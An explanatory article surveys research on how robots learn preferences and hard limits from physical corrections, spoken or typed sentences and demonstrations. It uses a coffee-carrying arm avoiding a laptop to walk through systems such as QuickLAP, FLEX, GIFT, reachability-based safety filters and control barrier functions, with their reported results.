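Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, built a system that learns from a push and a sentence together. A language model receives the sentence, the list of features and the amount by which the push changed each one. For every feature, it supplies three numbers:

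- r is 1 if the sentence concerns this feature and 0 if not.
- μ is the suggested change to the feature's weight.
- m is the model's confidence in that suggestion, from 0 to 1.

The system treats μ as a noisy measurement of how far the current weight is from what the person wants. It combines this with the push using Bayes' rule, which leads to the following update for each feature:

new weight = old weight + (σ² × Δ + μ) / (Λ × σ² + 1)

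Δ is the change the push made to the feature. σ² is roughly ((1 − m)/m)², and is larger when the system relies less on the words. A larger Λ makes the weight change less. With the published settings, Λ is about 1 for a feature the sentence concerns and about a million for any other. The formula uses rewards, so a higher weight on clearance from the laptop makes the arm stay farther from it.

Suppose a push alone would raise the weight on clearance by 0.3, and the language model suggests raising it by 1.5. If the model's confidence is 0.9, the weight rises by about 1.49. At 0.5 it rises by 0.9, and at 0.1 by about 0.31, hardly more than from the push alone. One clear sentence can therefore change the weight as much as several pushes, while a vague one does little harm.

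To keep the learning stable, the implementation limits the suggested change to five times the change that the push made to the same feature. If nobody pushes the arm, the limit is zero, so the system as published would learn nothing from a person who says "not over the laptop" from across the room. Abi Nader and colleagues leave corrections by language alone to future work.

### What the words contributed

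The researchers first tested the system with simulated corrections. In one task, a simulated arm carried a block past an obstacle on the shortest route to its goal. Pushing the arm clear of the obstacle also pushed it away from the goal, so a robot that learned only from pushes could wrongly give less weight to reaching the goal. The other tests used a driving simulator, where a turn of the steering wheel took the place of a push. The researchers measured error as the average squared difference between the learned and true weights, after scaling both sets to the same overall size.

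| Scene | Error, pushes alone | Error, pushes and words | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm with obstacle | 0.102 | 0.044 | 56% |
| Road with cone | 0.692 | 0.207 | 70% |
| Road with cone and puddle | 0.594 | 0.076 | 87% |
| Three lanes, with another car | 0.450 | 0.347 | 23% |
| Four lanes, with several cars | 0.319 | 0.206 | 35% |

The paper's abstract reports a reduction of over 70%. That matches the results for the two simplest roads but not for the arm or the busier roads, though words helped in every scene.

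With the arm, the improvement seems to have come mostly from μ, the suggested change to the weight. When the system used the words only to select which features a push could affect, the error was 0.100, barely lower than with pushes alone.

More surprisingly, a version that left the push out of the update formula had an error of 0.043 with the arm, about the same as the full system's 0.044. But the language model in this version still received a description of how the push had changed each feature, for instance that it had moved the arm away from the obstacle and also away from the goal. This description must have helped a great deal, since the six test remarks included "Go left" and "AHH!" When the researchers withheld it, the error rose considerably. The result therefore shows that a language model can do the work of the update formula if it is given information about the push, but not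 that the sentence alone is enough.

### Tests with people

Twelve expert users then corrected a simulated arm with a handheld controller while speaking into a microphone. Both versions that used language again beat pushes alone. Each correction took about three to six seconds to process, including recording, transcription and two calls to the language model. An arm moving at a quarter of a meter per second would travel 0.7 to 1.5 meters in that time, and the direct path for the coffee is only 0.8 meters. The researchers expect faster models to bring the delay below a second. Until then, the user would have to push the arm away from the laptop on the current trip, because the spoken correction could help only on later ones.

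The difference was larger when 15 non-experts used the driving simulator. The full system learned more accurate weights than the system that used only pushes (p = .040) or the version without the push in its formula (p = .015). Participants also preferred it to both, and found it easier to understand and more collaborative than the pushes-only system. They did not find it significantly easier to use or more predictable.

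People's remarks were messier than the simulated ones. Some participants gave instructions such as "move to the right lane," which matched none of the robot's features, and one said "stay away" while steering toward the obstacle. The full system performed better because it could use the steering when the words were unclear. The studies were small, and several of the differences barely reached statistical significance, but they suggest that physical corrections are a useful backup for real speech.

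The system can adjust only the features its designers gave it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* describes a way to add, broaden or hide features.

### When the detour gets longer

Suppose the feature is right, and two pushes have taught the coffee arm a weight w of 1.2. The next day there are boxes on the table, and the shortest way around the laptop is 1.7 meters instead of 1.1. The direct path still has a cost of 0.8 + 0.3 × 1.2 = 1.16, below the detour's 1.7, so the arm carries the coffee over the laptop. To prevent this, w would have to exceed 3.

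The robot learned the weight correctly from the evidence it had. People stop correcting a robot once it does what they want, so the weight tends to stop rising soon after it passes the value the current layout requires. The two pushes showed only that w should be more than 1, not whether the person would accept a detour of 1.7 meters, because that choice never came up. With the same learning rate, the arm would need four more pushes before it went around the boxes.

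When the weight w is 1.2, the arm will travel up to 1.2 extra meters to avoid each meter over the laptop. If the detour is any longer, the arm will pass over the laptop, so a weight like this can express a preference but can't forbid a path entirely.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make a similar argument about training neural networks. Engineers often handle a requirement by adding a penalty with a fixed weight, but the weight sets a trade-off, not the level the network must reach. A weight that works for one task may fail on another. In one of their tests, a classifier had to give one answer an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and each either missed the target or overshot it by several points. A finer search might have found a weight that worked, as they acknowledge, but only for that problem.

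Sometimes no weight makes the planner choose the best route the person would accept. Suppose the person doesn't mind if the cup crosses 0.1 meters of the laptop's corner, and the shortest route they would accept does this, passing among the boxes, and is 1.45 meters long. Its cost is 1.45 + 0.1w, which is lower than that of the direct path only if w is above 3.25, and lower than that of the full detour only if w is below 2.5. No weight meets both conditions, so the planner will never choose this route. A planner with the rule "at most 0.1 meters over the laptop" would choose it.

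With a very large weight, such as w = 100, the arm would take almost any detour that fits in the room. But if the cost depends on distance from the laptop, as in Sharma and colleagues' maps, a weight that large also pushes the cup as far from the laptop as it can go, perhaps to the edge of the table. It can also outweigh other costs, such as the one for keeping the cup upright.

*Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints* (2020) compared two kinds of penalty for a robot arm that had to move as fast as possible without exceeding limits on its joints. One took away the reward when the arm broke a limit, and the other reduced it gradually as a joint got closer to one. Neither prevented violations. The gradual penalty came closer to preventing them, but it also discouraged the arm from approaching its limits, which the task required it to do.

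Ramirez and colleagues recommend stating the required level and letting the weight adjust until the system meets it. The coffee arm would store "zero meters over the laptop", and its planner would raise w in each new layout until the path met that limit. The weight would end up just above 1 on the clear table and just above 3 among the boxes, and nobody would have to push the arm again. Ramirez and colleagues still consider ordinary penalties better for preferences, which have no clear line between acceptable and unacceptable.

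The tests of QuickLAP cannot show how a learned weight would handle a firm prohibition, because the simulated person's wishes were a set of weights. For the arm, the true weights were 10 for clearance from the obstacle and 25 for getting the block to its goal. Real people may not think in weights. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a simple goal plus a few hard constraints often describes behavior more concisely than a complicated reward does. If "not over the laptop" is one of those constraints, the robot should learn where the boundary lies, and a safety filter could then enforce it however long the detour.

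## How does the robot decide which feature of the scene the person meant?

If the coffee arm has no feature for the laptop, it can learn the wrong thing from a push. Suppose it measures path length, and the person pushes the cup clear of the laptop, making the path 0.3 meters longer. Under the update rule of Losey and colleagues, with a learning rate of 2, the weight on length drops from 1 to 0.4. A second push that adds the same length lowers it to −0.2. The robot now prefers longer paths but has not learned to avoid the laptop.

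A feature can also be too specific. "Distance to the laptop" is useless once the owner puts the laptop away and leaves a phone in its place.

A feature may also be irrelevant to the correction. If a bowl stands next to the laptop, every push away from the laptop is also a push away from the bowl, and the robot may start to avoid bowls. The right weight for the bowl is zero, but the robot would need corrections with the bowl in several places to learn this from pushes alone.

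### Noticing that no feature fits

A robot should at least notice when none of its features explains what a person did. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed a way to do this for pushes and demonstrations, though not for speech. They assume that people push efficiently. If someone wants the cup lower, they will push mostly downward. The robot therefore compares the actual push with the weakest push that would have changed its features by the same amount:

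confidence = k / (2λ × (u² − m²))

Here u is the strength of the actual push, m is the strength of the weakest push that would suffice, k is the number of joints and λ is a constant.

Suppose the robot measures only the cup's height, and someone pushes with a strength of 10. If a push of 9.8 would have lowered the cup just as far, u² − m² is about 4. If the person pushed mostly sideways and a push of 2 would have been enough, u² − m² is 96, and the confidence is about 24 times lower. The robot uses this confidence to estimate the probability that the push concerned a feature it knows, and changes its weights less when that probability is low.

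Twelve people tested the method by correcting a robot arm carrying a cup. When they corrected a feature the robot did not measure, the method brought the arm's final path closer to the intended one than ordinary learning did (p = .001). It made no significant difference when the robot already measured the feature. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the method.

The method can fail when a known feature changes along with the missing one. In another test, Bobu and colleagues asked people to guide the arm so that the coffee stayed away from their own bodies, a distance the robot could not measure. Some of these paths also stayed well away from a laptop, a distance it could measure, and the robot concluded with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. Such coincidences are more likely when the list of features is longer. Even when the method works, it only makes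 the robot learn less and does not identify which feature to add.

### Adding a missing feature

A language model can suggest the feature. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced ALGAE, a system that gives the model a path a person demonstrated and the path the robot currently rates best. The model names a single feature that would explain the difference and writes code to compute it. The robot then relearns its weights from the demonstrations, and the process repeats until the robot's path is close enough to the person's.

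The researchers scored each path from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for the best. In one simulation, an arm carrying coffee had no feature for the laptop. ALGAE found one, and its paths scored 0.93 after the laptop had moved. When the language model instead listed all the features that might matter, without a demonstration, the score was 0.54. But when the missing feature was distance from a person and that person had moved, ALGAE scored 0.53, the same as a language model that chose both the features and their weights by itself.

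Nobody spoke to the robot in these tests. Peng and colleagues used the true features to decide when to stop the process, but a robot in someone's home would not have that information. ALGAE also never removes or broadens a feature, so a mistaken addition stays on the list.

### Three ways to edit the list

The system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, called FLEX, can add, broaden and remove features, and it starts from what the person says. It treats the sentence as evidence about how the robot's feature list differs from the person's:

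P(person's list | robot's list, sentence) ∝ P(sentence | person's list, robot's list) × P(person's list | robot's list)

A person is likely to say "Don't spill on my laptop" if they care about the laptop and the robot has no feature for it. The researchers assume that every list is equally likely before the person speaks, so the last factor drops out. Instead of calculating the remaining probability, FLEX uses a language model to propose, in three steps, a list that would explain the sentence.

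In the first step, ADD, the model checks whether the existing features already cover the sentence. If they don't, it names one new feature and writes the code for it. The sample code in its prompt measures how far the gripper is inside a 0.4-meter radius around an object and returns zero outside it, so it doesn't keep pushing the cup farther away, unlike the maps of Sharma and colleagues. Like those maps, it ignores height.

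In the next step, GENERALIZE, the model writes down why the person might have made the remark, then uses a list of each object's properties to check whether any feature should cover a broader class of objects. In the coffee task, the laptop is "rectangular," "metal" and "electronic," and the phone is "lightweight," "metal" and "electronic." Either shared property would extend the feature to the phone, but only "electronic" fits the purpose of preventing spill damage. The robot was given these lists with the right property already included. In a real kitchen, it would have to work out the properties from camera images.

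The sample code also averages over all matching objects. If the feature covers electronics and its weight stays the same, passing over one of four widely spaced devices on the table adds only a quarter of the penalty it would add if that device were alone. The arm might then pass over a laptop that it would have avoided on an emptier table.

Finally, in MASK, the model goes through the features one at a time and drops those the task doesn't need. This step comes last so that it applies to the final version of each feature.

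FLEX uses the sentence only to choose features and learns their weights from demonstrations. After someone says "not over the laptop," the robot has a feature for being over the laptop, but it needs examples of good paths to learn how much weight to give it. QuickLAP can use the words to change a weight, but only for features it already has.

### Five corrections at a coffee table

The researchers illustrate the three steps with a sequence of five scenes. The person always wants to keep coffee away from electronic devices, but the objects on the table change.

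The first scene contains only a bowl. The person wrongly thinks it matters and says, "Go near the bowl," so FLEX adds a feature for it. The second scene also contains a laptop. The person says, "Don't spill on my laptop," and FLEX adds a laptop feature. In the third scene, the bowl overlaps the laptop, so the bowl feature pulls the cup toward the area that the laptop feature keeps it away from. The person says, "Wait, ignore the bowl now," and FLEX removes the bowl feature.

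In the fourth scene, a phone overlaps the laptop. The arm avoids both, and the person says, "Good, don't spill on my laptop." But the robot has no feature for the phone and avoids it only because the laptop is in the same place, which no one could tell by watching the arm. In the last scene, the laptop is gone, and the arm moves toward the phone. The person says, "Don't spill on my phone too," and FLEX broadens the laptop feature to cover all electronics.

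In the simulated tests, FLEX usually learned the full preference after one or two corrections, so it presumably often broadened the laptop feature before anyone mentioned a phone. This saves the person a correction if the guess is right, but if the person meant only the laptop, the robot has added a rule that nobody asked for.

### How well FLEX worked

The researchers first tested FLEX on seven problems in a simulated 9-by-9 grid, each requiring a different combination of edits. In the kitchen version, the correction was "Don't burn yourself on the stove," and the robot also had to learn to avoid a hot kettle. They compared FLEX with three alternatives: ALGAE, which now received the sentence as well as demonstrations; a method that started from a long list of features and only removed them; and a language model that rewrote the whole list in one step. The scores use the same scale from 0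 to 1.

| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE | Removal only | One-step rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalize | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalize | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalize | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

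ALGAE did well when the robot only needed an additional feature, but scored between 0.59 and 0.77 whenever the robot needed a broader feature. The one-step rewrite used the same language model as FLEX, so much of FLEX's advantage must come from splitting the work into separate decisions.

In 105 separate trials of each step, ADD made the wrong edit 8.6% of the time, GENERALIZE 5.7% and MASK 3.8%. If the errors were independent, all three steps would be right for about 83% of sentences. The scores in the table are higher than this might suggest, perhaps because some wrong edits do not change the robot's path and later steps can repair others.

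In the next tests, a simulated Franka arm, a common research robot, carried coffee near electronics, a lit candle near tissues and paper towels, or a bowling ball near a wineglass and a plate. Each of these three tasks had five stages like those at the coffee table. FLEX kept performing well as corrections accumulated, while the other methods got worse. But the researchers had designed each sequence to require all three kinds of edit. The results therefore show that each kind helps when it is needed, but they don't measure how often a robot in someone's home would need it.

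Twelve people then typed corrections while watching a simulated arm. Each used FLEX, ALGAE and the removal-only method, and could replay the path they were supposed to teach. They rated FLEX above ALGAE for task performance (p = .035), understanding what they wanted (p = .006) and avoiding unintended changes (p = .047). They rated FLEX significantly above the removal-only method only for understanding what they wanted (p = .031). Differences in ease of use and collaboration were not significant.

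The participants watched a simulation because some of the methods moved the arm erratically. The researchers later combined the typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the intended preferences. This is some evidence that FLEX can handle ordinary people's wording, but no one has yet used it to correct a real arm during a task.

According to the paper, FLEX relies on its language model's common sense and breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. A person might not care about an old laptop but want coffee kept away from a handwritten letter beside it. FLEX also ignores how strong a correction is. "Stay *even further* away from the laptop" names a feature already on the robot's list, so the list doesn't change and "even further" has no effect.

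### Treating a new object like an old one

A robot can also keep its features fixed and change how it classifies objects. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) starts with demonstrations instead of corrections. A language model compares the demonstrations with the robot's default paths and describes the person's purpose, for example "avoid liquids near water-sensitive electronics." When a new object appears, the model classifies it as relevant or irrelevant to that purpose. The robot treats relevant objects like the laptop and ignores the others.

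The purpose matters because appearances and names can mislead. A toothbrush looks like a paintbrush and has a similar name, but someone packing art supplies would want modeling clay instead. In simulated tests with more than 50 new objects, GIFT was better than the alternatives at predicting which of two paths a person would prefer. It beat the next-best method by 7% for carrying a mug past water-sensitive objects and by about 20% for packing a bag or storing things in a drawer.

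Amin and colleagues warn that the language model may describe the purpose too broadly or too narrowly, and that GIFT cannot abstain when uncertain. Zhang and colleagues' system instead uses a record of people's yes-or-no judgments to choose how broad a rule should be.

### When the sentence names nothing

When a person says only "Stay away," the robot has to work out what to avoid. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a demonstration to fill in the missing object. A language model compares the person's path with the shortest one. If the person's path bends around the laptop, they probably meant the laptop. The same method can complete a remark such as "Table," which names an object but not what to do about it.

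The model's suggestions included the correct interpretation 76.4% of the time, and it usually made only one suggestion. The test was fairly easy because the model had to choose among a table, a laptop and a person, and each simulated user cared about only one of them.

The robot described the scene with 19 numbers, such as the positions of the gripper and the laptop. Once the sentence was clear, the language model marked which numbers mattered. Hwang and colleagues tried two ways of using these marks. One deleted the irrelevant numbers, and the other kept them but penalized the robot during training if random changes to an irrelevant number changed the robot's judgment of a path.

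The language model's marks were sometimes wrong, so deletion performed poorly because it removed information the robot needed. The penalty worked much better with the same marks. A model that received the sentence but no marks needed, on average, 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well as the penalty. Deletion's poor performance is a reason for caution about FLEX's MASK step, which removes a feature entirely. If MASK drops the laptop feature by mistake, the robot cannot take the laptop into account until someone objects again and ADD restores the feature.

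### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

A push away from the laptop is ambiguous because it also changes the arm's posture, the length of the path and the distance to the table's edge. Words can reduce this ambiguity, but people can also correct the scene instead of the path, as Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) propose in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*. Their system, FERRET, replays the robot's path in extended reality while the person moves virtual objects until the path is acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop and the arm's path stays the same, the laptop must be what mattered.

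In one test, a harmless cup stood next to the laptop. None of the models could tell from the arm's movements which object to avoid, so they learned to avoid the area around both. When the training examples varied the laptop's position instead, one version of FERRET learned to avoid only the laptop. Two other versions, which had to work out spatial relations for themselves, ruled out too large an area.

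Ngui and colleagues also argue that pushes cannot express preferences about objects' properties or about how objects relate to one another. Their results only partly support this. In a third test, the robot had to avoid the laptop when carrying an open cup but not a closed one. All versions of FERRET partly learned this difference from movements of the arm, because the examples included both kinds of cup and the robot had information about which was which.

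The researchers made all the training examples themselves and have not yet studied how other people would edit a scene. When a person says "not over the laptop," the word "laptop" already gives the robot much of the information it would get from an edit that moves the laptop. Editing the scene might help more after "Not there," when the robot can't tell whether the problem is the laptop or the edge of the table.

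### Asking how much a feature matters

Once the robot has the right feature, it still needs a weight. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot shows the person two paths and asks which is better. For the coffee arm, one path might pass close to the laptop and the other farther away, with the two otherwise nearly the same.

To choose its questions, the robot first sorts its features into those it learned well from the person's demonstrations, those it learned poorly and those that don't matter for the task. It keeps what it learned about the first group, discards its estimates for the second and sets the weights of the third close to zero. It then asks about the pair of paths for which the person's answer should reduce its uncertainty the most. It can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about.

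In simulation, this produced paths that scored 13.0% higher after five questions than those from the standard method, which treats all features alike. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. Twelve people then answered questions about a simulated arm carrying coffee. Sorting the features in this way and telling people what to focus on each helped the robot learn more accurately (both p < .001), and combining them helped more than their separate effects would suggest. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But the researchers told the robot which feature the demonstrations had taught poorly, so the study did not test whether it could identify that feature itself.

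Focusing on one feature for too long can hurt performance. In simulations with one poorly taught feature, performance with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. The answers showed how the simulated person felt about that feature but not how to balance it against the others. One participant in the human study was similarly unsure how much priority to give the feature the robot had mentioned.

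Questions of this kind could supply the information about strength that FLEX ignores. But they cannot replace its ADD step, because Merker and colleagues assume that the robot already has every feature it might need. For example, the robot cannot ask about distance to the laptop if it cannot measure that distance.

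## How does a sentence become a limit the robot may not cross?

If crossing a rug only carries a fixed penalty, a robot will still cross it when the detour is long enough. Forbidding the crossing altogether takes a failure set, meaning the states the robot must never enter, and a safety filter that keeps the robot out of them. Santos and colleagues built a system that updates both from a sentence such as "Don't drive over the rug" while the robot is working.

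### From a sentence to a forbidden area

The robot starts with a map of walls and furniture, which make up its first failure set. Because a rug is flat, the mapping software treats it as open floor. When someone mentions the rug, OWLv2, a detector that finds objects from written descriptions, draws a box around it in the camera image. The camera also measures depth, so the system can work out which part of the floor the box covers. It then adds that area to the failure set:

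new failure set = old failure set ∪ area of floor inside the box

The system repeats this with new images as the robot moves. It uses only the pixels near the robot, since a box around a distant object can also include a lot of empty floor. Each update adds the new area to the failure set by union (∪), so the set can grow but never shrink.

On the coffee table, the same step would keep the robot out of the space above the laptop, which is roughly what the person asked for. It would also keep the robot out of the space above anything else inside the box, which might include the only clear strip of table beside the laptop.

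### When it is already too late to stop

The filter must act before the cup reaches the laptop because the arm needs distance to stop. Suppose the cup is moving straight toward the laptop at 0.5 meters per second, and the arm's only option is to brake at 1 meter per second squared. It needs 0.5² / (2 × 1) = 0.125 meters to stop. If the laptop is 10 centimeters away, the cup will end up over it even if the arm brakes immediately.

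Reachability analysis finds all such states in advance. It starts from a number g, which is positive outside the failure set and zero or negative inside it. For the cup, g could be the distance to the edge of the laptop. The analysis then gives every state s a value:

V(s) = max over the robot's actions, min over disturbances, of the lowest g from s onward

V is the smallest margin the robot will have left if it does its best to stay out of the failure set and disturbances, such as slipping wheels, are as harmful as possible. Ignoring disturbances, V is 10 − 12.5 = −2.5 centimeters when the cup is 10 centimeters away. If the cup is 20 centimeters away and the speed is the same, V is 7.5 centimeters, and the arm still has time to brake.

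The filter overrides the planner only when V is no longer positive, and then chooses the action that raises V most. Santos and colleagues make the filter intervene slightly early to allow for delays in the network and the motors.

Each new area in the failure set changes V. Recomputing V from scratch is slow, so the system starts from the old values. Most of them need no change, because a rug in one corner has little effect on states across the room.

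### How the robot behaved

The researchers compared robots with and without the filter, and with and without the information from the sentence. They used two simulated rooms, one with a workout area and one with an expensive rug. Only the robot with both the filter and the sentence respected all the limits. Its filter was active for 24% of the trip in one room and 62% in the other, and the robot reached its goal somewhat less efficiently.

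When the robot had the sentence but no filter, its planner treated the forbidden area as a large penalty. In the workout room, the robot failed to find another route and hit something. In the other room, it slowed down and then drove over the rug. A real robot showed the same pattern around an area marked with caution tape. With both the sentence and the filter, the real robot stayed out of the area and took 26 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 18 seconds for a robot that drove straight through.

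The timing of the command also mattered. In the workout room, updating V took about 3 seconds, and the robot kept driving under its old limits during that time. When the command came 12 seconds into the trip, the robot was too close to avoid the area completely, so the filter could only get it out as fast as possible. The coffee arm would have the same problem, since it could cover most of its direct path during the update.

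### What the guarantee covers

Reachability analysis guarantees mathematically that the filter can keep the robot out of the failure set indefinitely, provided the robot starts in a state with a positive V, moves as its model predicts and meets no disturbance larger than the model allows. But the guarantee covers the area the system inferred from the sentence, which may differ from the area the person meant.

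In the workout room, the match depended heavily on the wording. When the command named the "floor mat and weights," the inferred area was 0.83 times the true size, so the filter would let the robot drive over at least 17% of what the person wanted to protect. When the command named the "exercise station," the inferred area was 4.04 times the true size. It covered most of the room, and at least three-quarters of it was floor the robot could have used. In the room with the rug, different wordings gave areas much closer to the right size.

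*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, lists what a safety filter needs besides correct mathematics: valid constraints, up-to-date estimates of the robot's state, a corrective action the robot can carry out, and a fallback in case the calculation fails. A misunderstood sentence gives the filter an invalid constraint, which it will enforce as strictly as a valid one. Santos and colleagues recommend calibrating the detector's output so the robot has some assurance about the area as well.

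### Cheaper filters for arms

Reachability analysis becomes impractical when a robot has many moving parts. Santos and colleagues describe their robot with three numbers, two for position and one for heading. With 100 possible values for each, that makes a million states. An arm with seven joints needs an angle and a speed for each joint, or 14 numbers, which would make 10²⁸ states. Approximations exist, but many researchers use a simpler filter based on a control barrier function. If h is the distance from the cup to the forbidden area, the filter requires that

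rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

With α set to 1 per second, a cup 20 centimeters from the area may approach it at no more than 20 centimeters per second. At 5 centimeters, the limit is 5 centimeters per second, and at the boundary it is zero. Among the actions that meet this condition, the filter selects the one closest to the planner's. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) reports that these filters are fast and that researchers have used them on arms and with VLAs. Brunke and colleagues use this type of filter to stop an arm from carrying water above a laptop.

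### More kinds of limits

A forbidden area can't represent an instruction such as "move slowly near the crib." *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) extended the approach for wheeled robots by having a language model fill in a short form for each sentence. The form has fields for the type of constraint, the object, the distance to keep from it, and the maximum driving and turning speeds. One test sentence, "Fruits can fall from the trees," does not mention the robot, so the model had to infer what the robot should do.

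The form also allows limits that combine place and speed. For a sentence such as "Be extra careful near stairs," the safety margin is the larger of two numbers: how far the robot is outside the area around the stairs, and how far its speed is below the limit. The margin is negative only when the robot is inside the area and moving too fast. A coffee arm could use the same formula to move slowly near the laptop instead of avoiding it.

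The filter estimates a short-range version of V by trial and error. At each step, it simulates 50 possible sequences of actions, records the smallest margin along each, and searches again around the best one. Because it needs no precomputed table of values, it can take on a new constraint immediately. But it simulates only a short way ahead and may miss a safe action by chance, so it offers no formal guarantee of safety. The researchers argue that this matters little for a wheeled robot that can stop within a few steps.

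In simulation, the robot never broke limits on where it could go, but it broke speed limits in about 7% of runs. It was less reliable at reaching its goal. With vague instructions, such as the one about the stairs, it got there in only 60% of runs, because either the forbidden area was too large or the filter kept overriding the planner.

Feng and colleagues also tested the box method of Santos and colleagues with the new filter. For sentences such as "Avoid rugs," boxes made the forbidden area so large that the robot ran out of time in 45% of runs, compared with 5% when the system traced the object's outline. In a cluttered office, a real robot told "Don't go under the standing desk" reached its goal with the outline but not with the box.

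In 60 attempts to fill in the form, the language model was correct 52 times and returned a request for clarification instead of a guess the other 8 times. That is encouraging, but the attempts covered only 12 instructions, each tried five times, which is far less variety than a household would produce.

### Training one filter on many sentences

All of these filters need someone to write a formula for the failure set. That is easy for "stay 25 centimeters away from cars" but hard for "don't spill anything," since coffee can spill in many ways. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) instead trains a neural network to estimate V directly from camera images, the robot's position and a sentence. If the network gives the planned action a high enough score, the filter allows it. If not, the filter samples alternatives and picks the safe one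 closest to the original.

This approach could eventually suit an arm better than a map of forbidden areas, but the results so far are weak. In one simulated task, an arm had to put a block in place without touching the objects named in the sentence, such as a milk box. Without a filter, it hit one of them in 76% of runs. The filter lowered this to 46%, but the success rate fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, the filter lowered the collision rate only from 84% to 72%, while the share of dirt wiped up fell from 62% to 6%. Better vision alone would not solve the problem. When the researchers gave the filter the exact positions of the objects, the collision rates were still 46% in the block task and 48% in the wiping task.

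The filter did respond to the sentence. In another test of the block task, the researchers deliberately steered the arm toward objects. It touched a harmless object in 74% of runs and a forbidden one in 26%. The sentence made much less difference when the filter was tested with objects that were not in its training data, where the figures were 60% and 52%.

Training also requires many examples labeled as safe or unsafe. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether eleven vision-language models could do the labeling. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognized 95% of safe scenes but only 56% of failures. The researchers therefore used exact distances from the simulator instead, which aren't available in a real kitchen.

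Other learned filters are trained inside a world model, a network that predicts what happens next. *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that these filters have blind spots wherever the predictions are wrong. None of these learned filters has the guarantee that comes with a known failure set and an accurate model of the robot.

### What a filter costs the task

Even a filter that works perfectly can stop a robot from completing its task. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a real arm with two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle in the direct path. The system used the camera image, not a spoken instruction, to locate the obstacle, and a barrier-function filter kept the arm from hitting it.

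Without the filter, the arm hit the obstacle in every run, though it often finished the task anyway. With the filter, it never hit the obstacle. The table shows how often it finished the task, in 20 runs each.

| VLA and task | No filter | Filter | Filter and varied training |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 30% | 5% | 65% |
| π0.5, drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 35% | 40% | 75% |
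| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% |

The filter made π0.5 perform much worse. It also hurt GR00T N1.5's performance on the drawer task, but not on the sponge task. Huang and colleagues attribute the losses to how VLAs learn. A VLA imitates demonstrations, and if every demonstration followed the direct path, it hasn't learned to continue from anywhere else, so it can fail when the filter pushes the arm to one side.

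The last column shows the results after the researchers replaced many of the direct demonstrations with ones that curved or swung left or right. These contained no obstacles, so the people giving them didn't need to know what the filter would later forbid. Demonstrations of steering around an obstacle worked at least as well, with success rates of 75% to 90%. Even with varied training, π0.5 hit the obstacle in 20% to 35% of runs when the researchers switched off the filter, and more often when the obstacles were unfamiliar.

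*Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a smaller loss. Its filter prevented five failures but caused eight attempts that would have succeeded to fail, so successes fell from 40 to 37 out of 46 attempts.

A VLA carrying coffee could therefore obey "not over the laptop" and still fail to deliver the cup if it never learned another way across the table. Someone who sees the arm hovering beside the laptop may wrongly conclude that the correction was a mistake.

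### Limits that nobody stated

A robot might also protect the laptop before anyone objects. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) introduced CORE, which works out limits from camera images and general guidelines such as "follow pedestrian social norms." A vision-language model looks for signs of danger and describes safe and unsafe regions using the terms "on," "near," "around" and "between." For example, a wet-floor sign makes the area around it unsafe, and a row of traffic cones closes off the space between them. CORE marks these regions on a map of the floor, and a barrier-function filter keeps the robot out of the unsafe ones.

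The researchers tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. In half of the 60 trials, the planner's route led somewhere the robot shouldn't go. In the other half, the route was acceptable and the filter had to let the robot through. CORE succeeded in 95% of trials, compared with 98% for a version given the correct limits in advance and 55% for a version that had to choose its rules before seeing the place. On a real four-legged robot, CORE succeeded in 26 of 30 trials.

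CORE also has a probabilistic guarantee that the robot will stay out of unsafe regions on 90% of its trips. The guarantee depends on how reliably the system detects danger, which Ravichandran and colleagues estimated from the vision-language model's answers on a set of images. Most failures on the real robot happened instead because the system missed objects or put the limits in the wrong place. The guarantee may therefore be too optimistic for real rooms, although 30 trials are too few to tell.

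CORE can recognize dangers that most people would see, which might well include coffee above a laptop. But like FLEX, it relies on common sense, so someone still has to tell the robot about personal preferences.

### Learning a limit from the direction of a push

Pushes can also teach a hard limit. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, describe the limit with a weighted sum of features:

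g(path) = f₀(path) + θ₁ · f₁(path) + … + θᵣ · fᵣ(path) ≤ 0

A negative g means the path is safe. The robot knows the features but not the weights θ. Its planner adds a penalty of −γ ln(−g), where γ is a small constant. Unlike the fixed penalties in ordinary planners, this one grows without bound as the path approaches the limit, so no detour is long enough to outweigh it.

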